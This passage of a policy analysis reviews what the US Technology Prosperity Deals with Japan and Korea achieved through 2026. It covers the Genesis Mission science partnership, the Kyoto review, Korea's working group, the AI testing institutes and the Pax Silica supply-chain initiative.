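If Japan or Korea fails to fund an investment project, the United States can raise tariffs in response. The technology deals set no penalty if the testing institutes never agree on a way to measure AI models, or if nobody organises a joint export package. They also set no amounts or selection procedure. An official in Tokyo or Seoul who had to choose between the two sets of promises would put the investments first.

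### How much a non-binding deal can do

Some critics think the technology deals are mainly symbolic. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK US Tech Prosperity Deal*, an opinion piece, calls the British text "a vague word salad designed by committee". It criticises the lack of money and jokes that most technology companies can ship a product in less time than the governments allowed for setting up a working group. The Japan memorandum is more open to this criticism because it has no such timetable.

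Korea's science minister called the memorandum a symbolic promise, Asia Business Daily reported, though he presumably meant it positively. Donovan was more hopeful about what the deals could achieve with enough support, but he expected progress to be slow. Tangible results could take years because new joint projects might have to go through the full proposal and review process in each country.

One argument for soft agreements is that they are quick and easy to make. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, whereas the Trump administration signed three TPDs in six weeks. Much of the planned work also needs no legal force. Technical standards are mostly voluntary, and two national delegations can agree on a common 6G position before a meeting without being bound by a treaty. The Japan memorandum names the agencies responsible for that work, and their officials can cite the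 text when asking for staff or a travel budget.

Heidlage and Ngiow expected the two Asian deals to influence global norms, including discussions at the AI summit in India in February 2026. They also told clients to watch for closer alignment of rules on AI and on where companies must store data. Both are consultants who advise companies on such changes, and their forecast would be hard to confirm even if it came true, because many governments and firms shape any one standard.

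BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal* puts more weight on procedure, welcoming the British deal's ministerial working group and yearly reviews as "tangible mechanisms for sustained cooperation and accountability". This is a fair point, because even under a soft agreement, officials who must report to a minister every year have a reason to get something done. But the timetables for both start only when the deal becomes operative, so the trade condition could delay them along with the rest of the deal. Korea and the United States have since set up their own working group, which first met on 9 April 2026, according to Digital Today.

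A non-binding deal can also affect a country's own laws, because ministers who want to keep a partner happy can change the law themselves. Although the British deal has no legal effect, lawyers quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons wanted to be sure that it would not change the UK's approach to data protection and copyright. They were relieved that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told the BBC that AI companies had received no guarantees on copyright. Korea is more exposed to such pressure than Japan because it has a stricter AI law and faces a list of American complaints about its digital rules.

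## What was done under the deals, November 2025 to December 2026

By December 2026, the United States had done more visible work with Japan than with Korea. Kratsios and his Japanese counterpart reviewed the first year of their deal in October, and the two governments published a joint statement with some concrete results. The United States and Korea had a working group due to report by the end of the year. But the largest project on the Japanese side is run by ministries that never signed the deal, and governments tend to credit their latest agreement with any recent cooperation.

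### Japan's first months

Five months after the Japan deal, the White House credited one piece of work to it. *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026), a fact sheet on a March summit, said the two countries were cooperating on biotechnology and drug supply chains "under the October 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal".

The fact sheet also lists a new memorandum of understanding between Argonne National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory, and RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia. It covers computing architectures, the designs that determine how processors, memory and networks work together. The fact sheet does not credit this project to the technology deal, though the governments could easily have claimed it because the Japan deal's memorandum includes high-performance computing as a focus area. The laboratories and companies could probably have agreed on the project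 without the deal.

The White House also listed a Japanese lunar rover with a pressurised cabin for astronauts, and a mission to the moons of Mars due for launch later in 2026. Space missions take many years to plan, so neither project can have begun under a deal that was only five months old.

### The Genesis Mission partnership

On 4 June 2026, the US Energy Department, Japan's science and education ministry, and its industry ministry announced a $1 billion partnership under the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for speeding up science with AI and the US government's supercomputers. The partnership made Japan the programme's first foreign partner. The Energy Department and the Japanese science ministry plan to invest $500 million from each country over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*.

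By October the governments had launched all eleven of the partnership's joint research teams, which bring together twelve American national laboratories, another Energy Department research facility and twelve Japanese institutions. They work on quantum information science, fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science plan to develop such laboratories with American partners. The teams can use the Energy Department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

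It is unclear how much of the partnership is due to the deal. The U.S. Department of Energy wrote that the partnership "builds on" the deal, and the memorandum includes quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, which are also part of the partnership. But OSTP and Japan's Cabinet Office signed the deal, and neither runs the partnership. The Energy Department and the Japanese science ministry had prepared it through their own statement of intent in January 2026. The partnership also includes particle physics, which the memorandum does not mention and on which American and Japanese laboratories have worked together for decades.

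The deal may still have helped, because a Japanese official defending $500 million in a budget can point to a text that a minister signed with the White House. But the ministries had to find the money themselves, and they might well have set up something similar without the deal.

### An indefinite science agreement

On 2 October 2026, the United States and Japan signed a protocol that extends their 1988 science and technology agreement indefinitely, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*US, Japan deepen technology partnership*, 2026). They also revised the agreement's intellectual property protections. In research agreements, such provisions typically settle who owns inventions that scientists from both countries make together.

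The short extension that McKenzie described should have run out in January 2026, so the protocol came late. IANS did not report how the governments covered the months in between, though they may have used another short extension. Japan's agreement now has no end date, while Korea's expires in 2033.

Cole Donovan had correctly read the Japan memorandum as a sign that this extension was coming. But the two countries had kept the agreement going since 1988 without a technology deal, and it would have needed another extension anyway. Because the protocol changes that older agreement, it would remain in force even if either government ended the technology deal.

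### The Kyoto review

Two days after the protocol, Kratsios met in Kyoto with Furukawa Toshiharu, who now held Onoda's post, to review progress under the deal. The memorandum doesn't require reviews, so officials on both sides evidently still thought the deal was worth their time. The State Department released Kratsios and Furukawa's joint statement on 5 October.

The governments agreed to promote trusted AI and pro-innovation regulation across the Indo-Pacific, IANS reported. This gives the joint export plans a region, which the memorandum's export clause does not specify. The United States reaffirmed a $20 million commitment that it had announced at the 2025 APEC summit, in the same week as the deals, and Japan said it intended to match it. Even if Japan does, the combined $40 million would cover only a small part of a large AI data centre, which can cost billions, but it could pay for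 training, trial projects or advice to regulators.

The robotics work goes beyond the memorandum, which doesn't mention robots. The plan is to combine Japanese hardware, robot manufacturing and industrial data with American AI models. Factory data matters because a model that controls a robot has to learn how real objects and machines behave, and text covers only part of that. The governments plan exchanges, joint research and development, joint challenges and a map of the supply chain.

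This plan also suggests what each country would supply to a joint AI stack, which the memorandum leaves open. In robotics, Japan would supply the machines and data, and the United States would supply the models. That suits Japanese robot makers but offers less to Japanese companies that develop their own AI models.

The other fields had reached different stages by October, as the table shows.

| Field | Done or under way | Still planned |
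|---|---|---|
| Drug supply chains | A list of essential active ingredients to study first; a platform for regulators to share information on advanced manufacturing | An analysis of the supply chains; ways to increase production; joint biomedical research |
| Quantum | No finished work reported | Secure supply chains; better measurement standards; uses of quantum sensors in health care |
| 6G | Joint research | Wider cooperation on digital connections in the Indo-Pacific |
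| Fusion | Research at JT-60SA and at DIII-D, an American facility | No new project reported |
| Space | The August launch of NASA's Roman Space Telescope, with Japanese optical parts and ground stations | No new project reported |

The drug work is the clearest result of the deal. In the memorandum, the governments said they would find and fix weak points in their supply chains. They have now chosen which active ingredients, the chemicals that make a medicine work, to examine first. An analyst can trace each one back to the factories and raw materials it depends on, and see whether a single plant or country could cut off the supply. The governments want to use the findings to plan more production, but they have not yet fixed any weak points.

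The quantum measures are at an earlier stage. So far, the governments have committed only to cooperate on measurement standards, which would let a buyer compare devices from different companies, and on quantum sensors, which can pick up very weak signals such as the brain's magnetic fields.

IANS's summary does not mention technology protection, although the White House had presented stronger protection as one of the deal's main gains. The summary covers secure supply chains at some length but lists no joint step on enforcing export controls. Governments don't always publicise enforcement work, so some may have taken place unannounced.

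### The term "super intelligence"

The joint statement calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to IANS. The term reflects a change in American official vocabulary, not an agreement between the two governments to build a new kind of machine. On 29 September 2026, six days before the State Department released the statement, Trump signed Executive Order 14434. He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and in documents other than statutes (Mills 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). He also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition.

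The new usage is confusing because the word already had a meaning. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Trump simply thinks "super" describes the technology better than "artificial" does. The Kyoto statement calls its robotics plan "physical SI". Engineers call this physical AI, meaning systems that control robots and other machines.

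Not all American officials have adopted the term "SI". Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Others take the order very seriously. Hendrix reports that on 13 November, with all US flights grounded, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected a reporter for saying "AI" when asking whether it might be to blame (*Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). Readers comparing the 2025 memorandum with the 2026 statement can read "SI" as "AI" throughout.

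### Korea's working group

Korea and the United States took their first step on 19 February 2026, when Bae Kyung-hoon met Kratsios in New Delhi during India's AI summit. They agreed to launch a working group to carry out the memorandum, DigitalToday reported. Korea's science ministry and the US State Department coordinate the group, which consists of officials and outside experts and has subcommittees for particular technologies. It first met on 9 April.

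Its agenda covers nearly everything in the memorandum: AI, research security, communications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic science. That is a lot for one group, and the list doesn't show which subjects have priority. The subcommittees could help by letting specialists in fields with little in common, such as quantum standards and drug supply, meet separately.

Bae said in February that the agreement to run a working group meant the two countries had begun work on tangible cooperation. That was fair, but the work had only begun, and the group's results will be the first real test of the Korean deal. The two governments planned to announce those results at the 12th meeting of their joint science committee, scheduled for the second half of 2026. It is unclear whether the committee had met by early December.

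Korea, unlike Japan, has a standing working group with named coordinators and an occasion to report. This may prove more useful than a single ministerial review. But Japan had ministries ready to fund joint research, and a working group can't provide that funding by itself.

Kim Jina, Korea's second vice foreign minister, also discussed AI with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, in San Francisco on 16 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026). Kim explained the aims of Korea's AI Basic Act. Helberg asked where Seoul's AI policy was heading and proposed more collaboration between companies. They agreed to encourage this collaboration in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI.

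Much of the meeting concerned investment. Kim asked for American support for Korean projects in the United States announced in October, and for reliable entry for the Korean businesspeople who would work on them. Neither official had signed the technology deal, and the agenda covered the wider economic relationship, so the talks are best treated as separate from the deal, although their subjects overlap.

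### The testing institutes and the export programme

The Cabinet Office of Japan's text assigned CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute to work on metrology and industry standards. A year later in Kyoto, the governments said they would hold more dialogue on AI and work towards best practices for industry standards, which is almost the same promise and still concerns future work.

IANS mentions no joint test, measurement method or standard from the two institutes. This is weak evidence that they have produced nothing, since a news summary can easily leave out technical work. But the governments announced the much less glamorous platform for drug regulators, so they would have had good reason to announce a finished AI test, and a reporter writing about AI would have had good reason to include it.

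Even less is known about CAISI's work with the Korean institute. AI is on the working group's agenda, but the plan DigitalToday described gives the institutes no specific task. A test that both institutes run on the same model, or a joint proposal to a standards body, would show that they had put the partnership into practice.

There is similarly little evidence of joint exports. The most obvious result would be a full-stack package under the American AI Exports Program that included Japanese or Korean companies, or that the United States sent to either country. IANS reports no such package in the Kyoto statement. The export clauses were meant to produce sales to third countries. The $20 million, the robotics plan and the matching of companies that Kim and Helberg discussed could all help prepare for exports, but none of them is such a sale.

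### Pax Silica and other groups

Part of the agenda has meanwhile moved to larger groups of countries. The most important is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began with a summit and a declaration in December 2025. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the two countries' recent memoranda on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology "accelerated the momentum" of their cooperation. The two governments were already treating the technology deal as one part of a broader economic effort within two months of signing it.

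A group makes sense for this work because an advanced AI chip may also depend on Dutch machines and a Taiwanese factory. The United States and Japan promised each other a more resilient supply chain in the memorandum, but they can't secure it on their own.

A further joint statement by several signatories, translated by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *AIがもたらす機会についてのパートナーシップに関する共同声明*, covers pro-innovation regulation, joint research and the AI stack, as the Japan memorandum does. It also gives much more weight to the physical side of AI, including energy, critical minerals and skilled workers, which the memorandum barely covers.

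Pax Silica members met again in San Francisco in November 2026, the day before the talks between Kim and Helberg. Kim signed a San Francisco Declaration there for Korea, The Korea Herald reported. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), a 16 November news item, probably refers to the same meeting. The declaration gave Korea a new multilateral text on AI and economic security, but its bilateral working group had not yet published results.

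Kratsios led a separate group effort on the day of the Kyoto review. At a science forum in the city, the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan and Korea, endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). They pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing power, support early-career scientists, and experiment with faster grants and prizes. These pledges overlap with the research clauses of both deals, but the countries did not make them under either deal.

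The Kyoto Vision is compatible with Kratsios's earlier rejection of global AI governance, because its pledges concern how governments support research and put no limits on AI companies. Britain also endorsed it, while its own technology deal was still in trouble. Endorsing a declaration is easy for a government, but Britain's endorsement shows that a country can join American science initiatives without a working TPD.
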